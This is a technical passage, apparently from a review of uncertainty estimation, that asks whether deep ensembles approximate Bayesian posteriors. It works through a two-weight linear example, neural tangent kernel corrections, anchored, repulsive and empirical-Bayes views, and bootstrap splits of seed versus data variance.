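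A benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, also suggests that the formula is the less important choice. They let classifiers decline to label ImageNet photographs when uncertain and measured accuracy on the rest. The few methods that beat a single ordinary network included both credal methods and methods that average over a distribution, and Hofman and colleagues infer that how the ensemble is built matters more than how its uncertainty is represented. That task used total uncertainty, so it provides little evidence about the epistemic measures themselves. They did use epistemic scores to detect unfamiliar images. The best methods again came from both groups, and deep ensembles clearly outperformed the single network.

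## When random initialisation samples a Bayesian posterior and when it does not

Any measure of disagreement depends on which functions the ensemble members compute, and a Bayesian would want those functions to be draws from the posterior. Random initialisation gives exact posterior draws in at least one setting, noiseless linear regression with more weights than observations. This case can be worked out by hand, and small changes to it show why random initialisation fails to sample the posterior in other settings.

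### A model with two weights

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only observation is y = 2 at x = (1, 1). Any two weights that sum to 2 fit this observation exactly. Each ensemble member starts with two independent standard normal weights and minimises the squared error by gradient descent. The gradient is a multiple of the input (1, 1), so each step changes both weights by the same amount. Training therefore brings their sum to 2 without changing their difference.

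A trained member therefore has weights (1 + s, 1 − s), where s is half the difference between its initial weights and has variance 0.5. It predicts 2 at (1, 1), 1 + s at (1, 0) and 2s at (1, −1). The variance of the prediction across members is 0 at (1, 1), 0.5 at (1, 0) and 2 at (1, −1).

If the Bayesian prior is the same standard normal distribution, the sum and difference of the weights are independent. A noise-free observation fixes the sum at 2 and gives no information about the difference, so the difference has the same distribution in the posterior as in the prior. Gradient descent also preserves this distribution, so every trained member is an exact draw from the posterior.

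The agreement depends on using the distribution of starting weights as the prior. If the starting weights had a standard deviation of 2, the members would fit the observation equally well, but the variance at (1, −1) would be 8. Programmers usually choose this scale to make training stable, and anyone who reads the spread as a posterior is treating that choice as a prior belief about the weights.

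Noise breaks the agreement. The posterior covariance of the weights in Bayesian linear regression, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take as their starting point, is

$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2}X^\top X+\frac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1},$$

where X holds the training inputs, σ² is the noise variance and λ the prior variance of each weight. With σ² = λ = 1, the posterior variance is 2/3 at (1, 1), 2/3 at (1, 0) and 2 at (1, −1). The ensemble has the right value only at (1, −1), a direction in which the data provide no information. At (1, 1), every member reproduces the noisy observation exactly, so the members agree on 2. The posterior mean there is 4/3, because the posterior attributes part of the observed value to noise.

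With a second observation at (1, −1), the data determine both weights, so all members converge to the same pair and the spread is zero for every input. The posterior, however, has a variance of 1/3 for each weight. In this model, the ensemble's spread includes only uncertainty about weight combinations that the data leave entirely undetermined. It omits the uncertainty that noise leaves in the other combinations.

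### Very wide networks

As a neural network's layers grow wider, each weight needs to change less to fit the data. If the weights are suitably scaled, the network's behaviour throughout training approaches that of its linear approximation in the weights, taken around their initial values. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) uses this limit to examine whether a trained ensemble is a sample from a posterior.

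Two kernels, functions that assign a number to each pair of inputs, describe the network. The first, K(x, x′), is the covariance between the outputs at x and x′ over random starting weights. In the infinite-width limit, the untrained network is a draw from a Gaussian process with covariance K, meaning that its outputs at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The other is the neural tangent kernel,

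$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x'),$$

which measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. In the limit, it is the same for every seed and stays constant during training.

Let X be the training inputs, y the targets and f₀ the function a member computes before training. Gradient descent on squared error, continued until the network fits the data, gives

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+a(x)\,\big(y-f_0(X)\big),\qquad a(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}.$$

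The trained network is the initial function plus a correction for its errors at the training points. Only f₀ varies with the seed, so the variance across an infinite ensemble is

$$K(x,x)-2\,a(x)K(X,x)+a(x)K(X,X)a(x)^\top.$$

For the ensemble to sample the posterior with prior kernel K and noise-free data, the row of coefficients must be K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹. These coefficients give the best linear prediction of f₀(x) from f₀(X), and the posterior variance is the mean squared error of that prediction. Gradient descent uses Θ in place of K. The two sets of coefficients agree when one kernel is a multiple of the other. In the two-weight model, both kernels equal the dot product of the inputs, so the ensemble there was exact.

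In a network with hidden layers, K and Θ generally differ. The last layer's weights contribute exactly K to Θ, and the earlier layers contribute the rest. As an invented example, suppose there is one training input and one test input. K is 1 for each input with itself and 0.5 between the two, while the corresponding values of Θ are 2 and 0.6. The trained network's coefficient is then 0.6/2 = 0.3, and the ensemble variance at the test input is 1 − 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.79. A posterior with prior kernel K has a variance of 0.75, and one with prior kernel Θ has a variance of 1.82. The ensemble's average prediction is the posterior mean for Θ, but its variance differs from that of both posteriors.

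He and colleagues prove that this ordering holds generally in the infinite-width limit, where a plain ensemble is at least as uncertain as the posterior based on K and at most as uncertain as the one based on Θ. They also report a known exception, which arises when training changes only the last layer. K then replaces Θ in the formula, and each member is an exact posterior draw for noise-free data. However, the hidden layers stay random and cannot adapt to the task.

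Their own remedy trains every layer and adds the missing variance by hand. Before training, it draws a second set of random weights w̃ for each member, sets those in the last layer to zero, and forms the function

$$\delta(x)=\nabla_w f(x,w_0)\cdot\tilde w,$$

where w₀ is the member's own starting weights. In the limit, δ is an independent random function with covariance Θ − K. The member's output is f + δ, and δ stays fixed while f trains. The untrained sum therefore has covariance Θ, which matches the kernel that governs training, and the trained sum is an exact draw from the posterior based on Θ. In the numerical example, δ supplies the missing 1.03 of variance. The extra computation is small compared with ordinary training.

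He and colleagues tested this on networks of finite width. On 20 noisy points from the curve x sin x, grouped in two clusters, the modified ensemble of networks with 512-unit hidden layers closely matched the posterior computed exactly from Θ, while the plain ensemble was overconfident away from the data. On handwritten digits, modified ensembles of ten networks had an error rate about 0.2 percentage points higher than plain ensembles on ordinary test digits. When the test set also contained letters, which the networks could only misclassify, the modified ensembles' error rate among predictions with confidence above 0.6 was more than 15 percentage points lower. On a harder image task, with photographs for training and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the two kinds of ensemble showed no clear difference.

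The wider intervals aren't necessarily better, because the prior based on Θ can be wrong, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The theory also covers squared-error loss when hidden features barely change during training. Networks in ordinary use learn their features, so the exact result does not apply to them.

### Adding the noise and a prior

Correcting the kernel doesn't restore the uncertainty due to noise that the two-weight example lost. Osband and colleagues have a remedy that is exact for linear models with Gaussian noise. For each member, it adds fresh noise of variance σ² to every target, giving ỹ, and draws a vector w̃ from the prior. It then minimises

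$$\sum_i\big(\tilde y_i-w\cdot x_i\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\lVert w-\tilde w\rVert^2.$$

The minimiser is an exact draw from the posterior. Each ensemble member fits slightly different targets, which restores the uncertainty due to noise. Each member is also pulled towards its own draw from the prior, which keeps their predictions different where data are missing.

An equivalent form for linear models gives each member a fixed random function and trains a second function, with a penalty on its size, so that the sum fits the noisy targets. Osband and colleagues recommend this version for deep networks, under the name randomised prior functions. Its advantage is that the starting weights no longer have to be both the prior and a good place to begin training. The method was designed for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. If the program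 has never received a reward, its ensemble members may all predict zero everywhere, which gives it no reason to explore. Fixed random functions make the members disagree about situations the program has not met. For deep networks the method is no longer exact, and in the wide limit it still does not account for the difference between K and Θ. He and colleagues combine it with their δ to handle both problems.

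Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, leave the targets alone and vary only the point towards which the penalty pulls. Ordinary weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. Their anchored ensembles pull each member towards its own random draw from the prior. They prove, for Gaussian priors and likelihoods, that this gives the correct posterior mean but generally too little variance, because the covariance across members is

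$$\Sigma_{\text{post}}\,\Sigma_{\text{prior}}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\text{post}}$$

instead of Σ_post. The table applies the formulas to the two-weight example, with a noise variance of 1 wherever the method or posterior takes noise into account.

| Variance of the prediction | at (1, 1) | at (1, 0) | at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Ensemble with weight decay towards zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
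| Anchored ensemble | 0.22 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Noisy targets and random prior draws | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Exact posterior, no noise | 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Exact posterior, noise variance 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |

Weight decay removes the spread because the penalised problem has a single solution and every member converges to it. Anchoring restores the full variance at (1, −1), where the data do not constrain the prediction, and a third of it at (1, 1).

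Pearce and colleagues identify two conditions under which anchoring is exact. The first applies to parameters that don't affect the fit to the training data but may affect new predictions. An example is the outgoing weight of a hidden unit that is inactive for every training input. The second applies to parameters that can compensate for each other perfectly, so the data fix one combination of them and leave the rest free. Pearce and colleagues argue that both conditions hold partly in large networks. A wider distribution of anchors would make the method exact in all Gaussian cases, but choosing its width requires knowing in advance how tightly the data constrain each combination of weights.

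Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation by Fitting Prior Networks*, estimate uncertainty separately from the prediction task. They train a network to match the outputs of a fixed random network at the training inputs, without using the labels. The outputs should match near the data and differ elsewhere, so the squared difference between them is used to estimate uncertainty. In the two-weight model, if the trained network's weights start at zero, the expected squared difference is 0, 0.5 and 2 at the three inputs, the same as the noise-free posterior variance. If they start from their own standard normal draw, these values double, so the estimate tends to be too high.

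### Several modes with equal weights

None of these exact results applies to an ordinary deep ensemble, so the case for calling it Bayesian has to rest on approximation. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, object to the "non-Bayesian" label that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave the method. They argue that all Bayesian inference for deep networks is approximate, so it is more useful to compare methods by how closely they approximate the Bayesian model average.

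Averaging predictions over the posterior can be treated as a numerical integration problem. The integral is over millions of weights, but a user can evaluate the network at perhaps only 10 to 100 settings of them. Each setting should therefore come from a region with substantial posterior probability and compute a different function from the others. Weights drawn from one basin of the loss, a region from which gradient descent leads to the same solution, tend to compute nearly the same function. Variational inference with a single Gaussian draws all its samples from one such basin. Training from new seeds usually reaches different basins and different functions, a claim that experiments can test directly.

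On this view, the ensemble members need not be posterior samples. Wilson and Izmailov argue that exact samples would be a poor choice when only a few networks can be evaluated, because some might be redundant. In a small regression problem, they compared ensembles of up to 50 networks with a reference built from 5,000 Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples. Adding networks kept bringing the ensemble's predictions closer to the reference, while adding samples from a single-Gaussian approximation of the posterior hardly helped.

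Wilson and Izmailov also answer the objection that ensembles have no prior. Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and training with it moves the weights towards a peak of the posterior. But the two-weight example shows that this prior does not create the spread between members. With weight decay, the members agreed everywhere, even at (1, −1), where the posterior variance was 2. The members of a deep ensemble trained this way differ only because training can reach more than one minimum of the loss. Wilson and Izmailov accept that ensembles are often a silly approximation when the posterior has a single peak, but reply that the posteriors of neural networks have very many peaks.

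Equal weighting is harder to defend. The posterior weight of a basin depends on how well its solutions fit the data, how large it is and how plausible the prior makes it. Wilson and Izmailov expect these to be nearly equal across members, since all reach a similar loss and the surrounding geometry should be similar. But small differences in loss or basin width can produce large differences in weight. If two members differ by 0.001 nats in average training loss over 50,000 examples, their total log-likelihoods differ by 50, and under equal prior densities the posterior density at the better one is about 5 × 10²¹ times higher. Similarly, a basin that is 1% narrower than another in each of 1,000 directions has a volume about 23,000 times smaller. The same problem arises if the ensemble is treated as numerical integration, because each point then stands for a region and should be weighted by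 that region's contribution.

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, derive the weights that independent training actually gives. They consider gradient descent with very small steps on a loss with local minima m₁, m₂ and so on. Under technical conditions, the distribution of a trained member's weights approaches

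$$\sum_i Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i}.$$

Here Θᵢ (unrelated to the kernel Θ above) is the set of starting weights from which training reaches the minimum mᵢ, Q₀(Θᵢ) is the probability that a random start falls in that set, and δ places all the probability on a single point. The probability of each minimum is therefore how often initialisation leads to it.

That frequency can be far from the posterior probability. Suppose 80% of starts lead to solution A and 20% to solution B, but B makes the observed data ten times as probable. If the peaks at A and B are equally wide and have equal prior density, the posterior probability of B is 10/11, or 91%. On average, four out of five ensemble members will still be copies of A, and adding members only brings A's share closer to 80%. Wild and colleagues conclude that the method is not Bayesian "in any commonly accepted sense of the word". Their theorem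 assumes that the minima can be counted, whereas those of deep networks typically form continuous sets. They say that a similar result holds for such sets and that the dependence on initialisation remains.

Wilson and Izmailov concede that ensembles do not converge to the posterior as members are added, but reply that variational inference with a Gaussian does not converge to it either. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of convergence, but leaves open whether a few equally weighted modes give better predictions than one carefully weighted mode.

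Experiments by Wild and colleagues help explain why theoretically sounder methods don't always beat plain deep ensembles. They added noise to every training step, scaled so that members would become samples from the posterior if trained for long enough. Over eight regression datasets, neither this version nor one in which the members also repelled each other was consistently better than the plain ensemble. They also ran each method on a toy loss with 2,000 minima, using 20 members and the same starting points. The members ended up in the same minima under every method, and 16 of the 20 were each alone in their minimum. Noise moved a member around inside its basin but almost never out of it, so initialisation decided which basins the ensemble covered.

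### Repulsive ensembles

If independent members can settle on the same solution, an obvious remedy is to make them interact. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all members together and add a force that pushes similar ones apart. With a similarity function k that is large for nearby weights, and a step size ε, member i takes the step

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\epsilon\left[\nabla\log p(w_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{w_i}k(w_i,w_j)}{\sum_j k(w_i,w_j)}\right].$$

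The first term moves the member towards weights with higher posterior density. The fraction estimates the gradient of the log density of the members, and subtracting it moves the member away from the others.

An example with a single weight and a standard normal posterior shows why the balance between the forces produces the right spread. The posterior term, −w, pulls members towards zero. If the members are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, the repulsion is w/s². With s = 0.5, the total force is 3w and the members move outwards. With s = 2, it is −0.75w and they move inwards. The forces cancel at s = 1, the posterior's standard deviation. Without repulsion, all members would collapse to zero. D'Angelo and Fortuin show that the same balance leads to the true posterior in the general case, in the limit of infinitely many members, where the density estimate becomes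 exact.

Repulsion between weights can still produce members that compute the same function, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function. D'Angelo and Fortuin therefore also apply the repulsion in function space, by comparing the members' outputs on a batch of training inputs and converting the resulting repulsion into weight changes. In a regression problem with two clusters of data, plain ensembles and those with repulsion between weights failed to show the uncertainty in the gap between the clusters. The function-space version closely resembled the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo posterior.

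Function-space repulsion had mixed results on images. The measure was the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. When uncertainty was scored by entropy, repulsion raised this probability from 0.958 to as much as 0.971 for networks trained on pictures of clothing. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, the probability fell from 0.843 for the plain ensemble to about 0.79, and accuracy fell from 85.6% to about 84.8%. Scoring by disagreement instead gave a small gain, from 0.736 to at most 0.758. The convergence proof assumes infinitely many ensemble members, so it doesn't cover ensembles of practical size. Comparing functions on training inputs is another weakness, because two functions can be similar there and very different elsewhere.

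*Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) applies function-space repulsion to an ensemble of last layers, so that the members can share the rest of the network.

### Ensembles as empirical Bayes

It is also possible to leave the ensemble unchanged and look for a prior that makes it Bayesian. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, do this with a procedure that chooses the prior from the data. Empirical Bayes, in the form they use, picks the prior π that maximises the marginal likelihood,

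$$p_\pi(D)=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}\big[p(D\mid w)\big],$$

which is the probability of the data averaged over the prior.

If any distribution can serve as the prior, the priors with the highest marginal likelihood are those that put all their probability on weights that maximise the likelihood, because the marginal likelihood is the likelihood averaged over the prior. One such prior assigns probability 1/M to each of M networks trained to that maximum. All M networks have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues conclude that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging.

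The proof is correct under its assumptions, but it cannot show that the amount of disagreement in a deep ensemble is right, because it holds for any amount. In the two-weight example, every distribution over weight pairs that sum to 2 is an optimal prior. One of these gives the initialisation's variance of 2 at the input (1, −1), and others give a variance of a million there. Another puts all its probability on the pair (1, 1) and has no variance anywhere. A single trained network also satisfies the theorem, as an ensemble with M = 1.

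Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They note that their criterion doesn't identify which optimal prior gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors may be too strong because they "trivialize Bayesian inference". They suggest looking for the most diverse optimal prior, or restricting the choice of prior so that some probability remains around the best solutions, but either would require changing the method.

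The equality also requires every member to have exactly the same, maximal likelihood. If members differed by 0.001 in average loss over 50,000 examples, the posterior would concentrate almost entirely on the best one. For classification, a maximum may not exist unless the weights are bounded, because scaling up the outputs of a network that classifies all its training data correctly can often keep raising the likelihood.

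The result of Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues is consistent with the theorem of Wild and colleagues because the two papers choose the prior at different times. Wild and colleagues fix the prior before seeing the data, and independent training then weights solutions incorrectly. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues choose the prior after training to fit whatever solutions it found, so the prior is no longer an independent source of information.

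### Variance as the effect of capacity

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, reach a different interpretation of the spread. They study random-feature models, which resemble networks whose hidden layer stays random while the output layer trains:

$$h(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i,x).$$

The ωᵢ are drawn at random and then stay fixed, φ uses them to compute D features of the input (D is not the dataset here), and training sets the θᵢ. When D is larger than the number of training points N, many choices of θ fit the data exactly. Gradient descent starting from θ = 0 finds the one with the smallest norm.

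Their main theorem states that the average of infinitely many such models equals a single model of infinite width, h∞, at every input. The variance across members is the average squared distance from their mean, so

$$\operatorname{Var}[h(x)]=\mathbb{E}\big[(h(x)-h_\infty(x))^2\big].$$

The variance among members therefore measures how far a model of this size typically is from one of unlimited size. Where the variance is large, more capacity would change the prediction, but the formula does not include the effect of additional data.

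Under one further assumption, the variance also has a Bayesian meaning. If the features behave like independent Gaussian draws, it becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}[h(x)]=r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1},$$

where r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process and the norm measures the complexity of the fitted function. The ensemble would then rank inputs in the same order as the posterior, though on the wrong scale. With six training points, increasing the width from 200 to 2,000 features divides the ensemble's variance by about ten, even though the posterior variance stays the same.

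Real features do not meet the Gaussian assumption. A ReLU feature, for example, outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise. It has only one weight per input, so its values at the training points can determine its value at a test point. Dern and colleagues show that the variance then need not be proportional to r²(x). In their experiment with six training points and 200 ReLU features, the two curves differed substantially. They conclude that, in general, the variance has no conventional interpretation as uncertainty.

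That conclusion follows for their model but leaves out a source of variance in deep ensembles. Their trained weights all start from zero, so the members differ only in their features. In the two-weight example, starting from zero would take every member to (1, 1), leaving no spread. If the output weights in a random-feature model start from standard normal values instead, a second component of variance appears. As the model grows wider, this component approaches the noise-free posterior variance rather than vanishing. He and colleagues describe this last-layer result. Members of an ordinary ensemble differ in both their initial features and their initial functions, and the theorem covers only the differences in features.

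Results from real networks also support the capacity reading. Dern and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of ensembles, such as four image classifiers, with a single network four times as wide. At individual inputs, the ensemble's predictions correlated strongly with those of the wider network, both on familiar data and under shift. Disagreement at an input is therefore not, on its own, evidence that collecting more data there would help. It may still have an epistemic component, because an input for which the data leave the answer open may also be one where a wider network would give a different answer.

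### What a posterior adds

A Bayesian posterior has a stated prior, which others can examine, criticise or replace. In a plain ensemble, training choices act as the prior, though they are usually not made for that purpose. In practice, Bayesian work often doesn't take full advantage of being able to scrutinise the prior. Gillis and Trappenberg observe that the choice of prior for neural networks remains under-examined. Wilson and Izmailov also point to cases of distribution shift in which ensembles predicted better than an exact Bayesian model average.

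A posterior also weights solutions by the evidence. In a plain ensemble, a member that fits the data badly counts as much as the others unless the user discards it, and a good solution that few starting points lead to will usually be missing. A Bayesian calculation would give the badly fitting solution less weight, and it would give the rarely reached one its full posterior weight if it could find it.

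The remaining difference appears when new data arrive. Bayes' rule uses the current posterior as the next prior, and the order of the observations does not affect the result. Suppose the two-weight ensemble has learned y = 2 at (1, 1) and then receives a noise-free observation of y = 1 at (1, 0). The two observations together determine both weights, so the posterior variance becomes zero everywhere. If the members continue training on the new observation alone, each moves from (1 + s, 1 − s) to (1, 1 − s). They now agree at (1, 0), but the variance of their predictions at (1, 1) rises from 0 to 0.5, even though the first observation had already determined the value there. If the observations arrive in the opposite order, the final variance is 0 at (1, 1) and 0.25 at (1, 0).

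Retraining on all the data avoids this, but every update then requires M complete training runs. The user could instead keep the members fixed and reweight them by how well each predicts the new observations. This is an exact Bayesian update under the prior of Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues, but with five members, most of the weight may soon fall on one of them. If all five are wrong, reweighting cannot produce a solution that none of them found.

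## Which sources of uncertainty a change of seed captures

In frequentist statistics, a prediction is uncertain if it would vary a lot were the whole study repeated many times, with newly collected data and a new seed each time. One can then ask whether the data or the seed caused the variation. Huang, Lam and Zhang divided the error of a trained network in this way in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021). They later replaced that draft with *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023), which drops some assumptions they had come to see as too restrictive.

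### Procedure, data and bias

Procedural variability is the difference between one network's prediction and the average prediction over all seeds, with the training data fixed. Data variability is the change in that average when the training data are a different sample from the same source. Bias is the error that remains after averaging over seeds and datasets, so every run shares it. Huang and colleagues define their third component more narrowly, as the error that arises when a class of models cannot represent the truth, and treat it as negligible for very wide networks.

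Write h for a network's prediction at some input, f for the true value of the function there, s for the seed and D for the dataset. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h-f)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_s(h)\big]+\operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_s[h]\big)+\big(\mathbb{E}[h]-f\big)^2.$$

Epistemic uncertainty can be split into procedural variance, data variance and squared bias. All members of a deep ensemble train on the same dataset, so their spread estimates only the procedural variance.

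The two-weight model from the previous section shows that we may learn little about the other terms from the first. Suppose the true weights are (2, 0) and the single observation, at (1, 1), is 2 plus noise of variance 1. Each member starts from standard normal weights and fits the observed value y exactly. Its final weights are (y/2 + s, y/2 − s), where s is now half the difference between its starting weights.

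| Error in predicting the true function | at (1, 1) | at (1, 0) | at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural variance (the members' spread) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Data variance | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Squared bias | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Expected squared error, one network | 1 | 1.75 | 6 |
| Expected squared error, average of five | 1 | 1.35 | 4.4 |

At (1, 1) the members all predict the same value, even though another noisy observation would have changed it. At (1, −1) they disagree, but most of the error is bias. Their spread would indicate the size of this bias well only if the true weights came from the same distribution as the starting weights. The average squared bias at (1, −1) would then be 2, equal to the members' variance. This assumption about the true weights is the frequentist counterpart of treating the starting weights as a prior.

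The last row of the table follows from a proof by Huang and colleagues that averaging M networks divides the procedural variance by M and leaves the data variance unchanged. Averaging doesn't reduce bias either. The disagreement among the members of a deep ensemble therefore measures the one part of the error that averaging them largely removes. It describes how far a single network might be from the average over seeds, but the user relies on the average of all the members.

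Huang and colleagues also show how to remove the procedural part with only one extra network. This second network starts from the same weights as the first but trains on targets equal to the average output of an untrained network, which is usually zero. Subtracting its output from the first network's cancels the effect of the starting weights. In the two-weight model, the second network ends at (s, −s), and the subtraction leaves (y/2, y/2) for every seed. The cancellation is exact in the limit of very wide networks. In a simulation with two inputs and 1,024 training points, the mean squared error was 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ for one network, 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ for an ensemble of five and 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ for the corrected network.

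They then build confidence intervals by retraining the corrected network on different samples of the data. Across 16 combinations of data size and dimension, their 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 100% of repetitions, compared with 86% to 99% for Monte Carlo dropout. These intervals reflect only variation in the data, because the correction has already removed the effect of the seed. The test point lay in the middle of the training data, so the experiment gives little evidence about predictions far from the data.

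*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the starting weights and the order of the data separately in language models with 300 million parameters. Across five runs each, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 with new starting weights, 0.0072 with a new data order and 0.0082 with both. If the two effects were independent, they would have combined to about 0.0105, although five runs give only rough estimates. Either change alone also gave most of the benefit of ensembling. This suggests that training amplifies small disturbances of any kind, not only changes to the starting weights.

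### A bootstrap that separates seed from data

If procedural variability is only part of epistemic uncertainty, the next question is how large a part. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out to measure this for classifiers, using mutual information. They begin with a formula for the mutual information of a Bayesian model after n observations, when n is large:

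$$I\approx\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},\qquad \sigma_k^2=\nabla p_k^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla p_k.$$

Here pₖ is the true probability of class k and ∇pₖ is its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. F is the Fisher information, which measures how well one observation, on average, distinguishes the true parameters from nearby ones. The variance of the fitted parameters over repeated datasets is F⁻¹/n, and the gradients convert it into σₖ²/n, the variance of the fitted probability. For a coin with an unknown chance of heads, the formula gives 1/(2n), which is about 0.005 nats after 100 flips, whether or not the coin is fair.

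The prior does not appear in the formula because a large dataset overwhelms it. The remaining term is the variation of a fitted model over repeated datasets, which the bootstrap imitates. Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the mutual information computed from bootstrapped models to the Bayesian value tends to 1. In their experiments, they give each training example a random positive weight instead of drawing examples with replacement, so every network trains on every example.

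A bootstrapped network depends on both its reweighted dataset b and its seed s. Write p with subscripts b and s for its prediction, and p̄ with subscript b for the average over seeds on dataset b. Adding and subtracting the average entropy of p̄ splits the bootstrap estimate exactly:

$$I_{\text{boot}}=\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}_b[\bar p_b]\big)-\mathbb{E}_b\big[H(\bar p_b)\big]}_{\text{resampling term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_b\Big[H(\bar p_b)-\mathbb{E}_s\big[H(p_{b,s})\big]\Big]}_{\text{seed term}}.$$

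Suppose training with two different seeds gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for a class on one reweighted dataset, and 0.7 and 0.3 on another. Averaging over seeds gives 0.7 for the first dataset and 0.5 for the second, and the difference between these averages produces a resampling term of 0.021 nats. The differences between seeds within each dataset produce a seed term of 0.092 nats, for a total of 0.113 nats. The seed term averages a quantity computed separately for each dataset, and an ordinary deep ensemble computes that quantity only for the original data.

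Jain and Bates trained B networks on the original data and another B on each of B reweighted datasets. They used B = 25 for three tasks, which is 650 networks per task, and B = 10 for ImageNet. They trained image classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ISIC, a set of 900 images of skin lesions, they trained a small network on features from an existing image model. For AG News, with 120,000 news articles in four categories, they fine-tuned an existing language model. They then fitted lines through the origin to compare the terms across test inputs.

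| Task | Resampling term relative to seed term (slope) | Rank correlation of deep ensemble and seed term | Deep ensemble relative to seed term (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| AG News | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| ISIC skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

The seed term was larger in every task. It makes up roughly 90% of the bootstrap total when the slope is 0.11, and about 60% when the slope is 0.66. The two tasks that began from existing models have the highest slopes, perhaps because less of the final network depended on random starting weights, though those tasks also differ from the others in data and architecture.

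The last two columns are weaker evidence than they seem, because the seed term is itself an average over deep ensembles, each trained on a reweighted copy of the same data. A high correlation with one more deep ensemble shows that reweighting the examples hardly changes where models with different seeds disagree, but it cannot show that this disagreement is epistemic.

Two features of the method affect the first column in opposite directions. One is that averages over a limited number of seeds still contain some seed noise, which enters the resampling term. When the spread is small, this noise raises the slope by about 1/B, so without it the values would be nearer 0.07 for CIFAR-10 and 0.20 for ImageNet.

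The choice of example weights has the reverse effect and is harder to correct. If a model can fit every training label exactly, changing the positive weights on the examples doesn't change which solutions fit best. In the two-weight model, noisy observations at (1, 1) and (1, −1) determine both weights, so every reweighting gives the same solution. The resampling term is therefore zero, although new noise would change both predictions. The networks in the study may not have fitted their data perfectly, but the more flexible they were, the more this method would understate data variability. When Jain and Bates instead drew examples with replacement, the slope rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.37 to 0.47 on AG News, but fell from 0.66 to 0.61 on ISIC, and the seed term remained the larger one.

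### Evidence from separate datasets

Studies that train on separate datasets avoid this weakness of the bootstrap. In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 non-overlapping sets and trained five networks on each to predict trip duration. Their averages imply a total variance of 0.0129 over datasets and seeds, of which 0.0096 was procedural. Data variance was about a third of procedural variance, within the range of Jain and Bates's slopes. The small number of seeds probably inflated this estimate of data variance. A deep ensemble trained on 1% of the data gave a variance of 0.0083, close to the procedural part.

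Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, studied networks that take a whole function as input and return another, which engineers use in place of slow simulations. In one experiment, they trained a network from each of 15 sets of starting weights on each of 50 independent datasets. When the training outputs lay on a regular grid, the starting weights usually explained the largest share of the variance in average error. Some sets of starting weights did better or worse than others on nearly all the datasets. The variance in error can be small even when the networks' predictions differ, so this experiment supports the taxi result only indirectly.

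For one of their architectures, the variation between seeds did reflect missing observations, as the usual intuition about disagreement suggests. Its networks matched the training outputs closely at the grid points, and the starting weights largely determined the values in between. Making the training grid as fine as the test grid supplied the missing observations, and the starting weights no longer dominated.

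On fine grids, a seed ensemble trained on one dataset usually estimated the 80th percentile of the networks' average error to within 10%. For many individual test functions, however, its estimate of the same percentile was off by more than 10% and depended on which dataset it was trained on.

### What the dominant seed term implies

Jain and Bates argue that the bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian mutual information, that the seed term makes up most of it, and that deep ensembles capture the seed term. They conclude that deep ensembles approximate the largest part of a correct estimate. However, the theorem and the experiments apply to different kinds of model.

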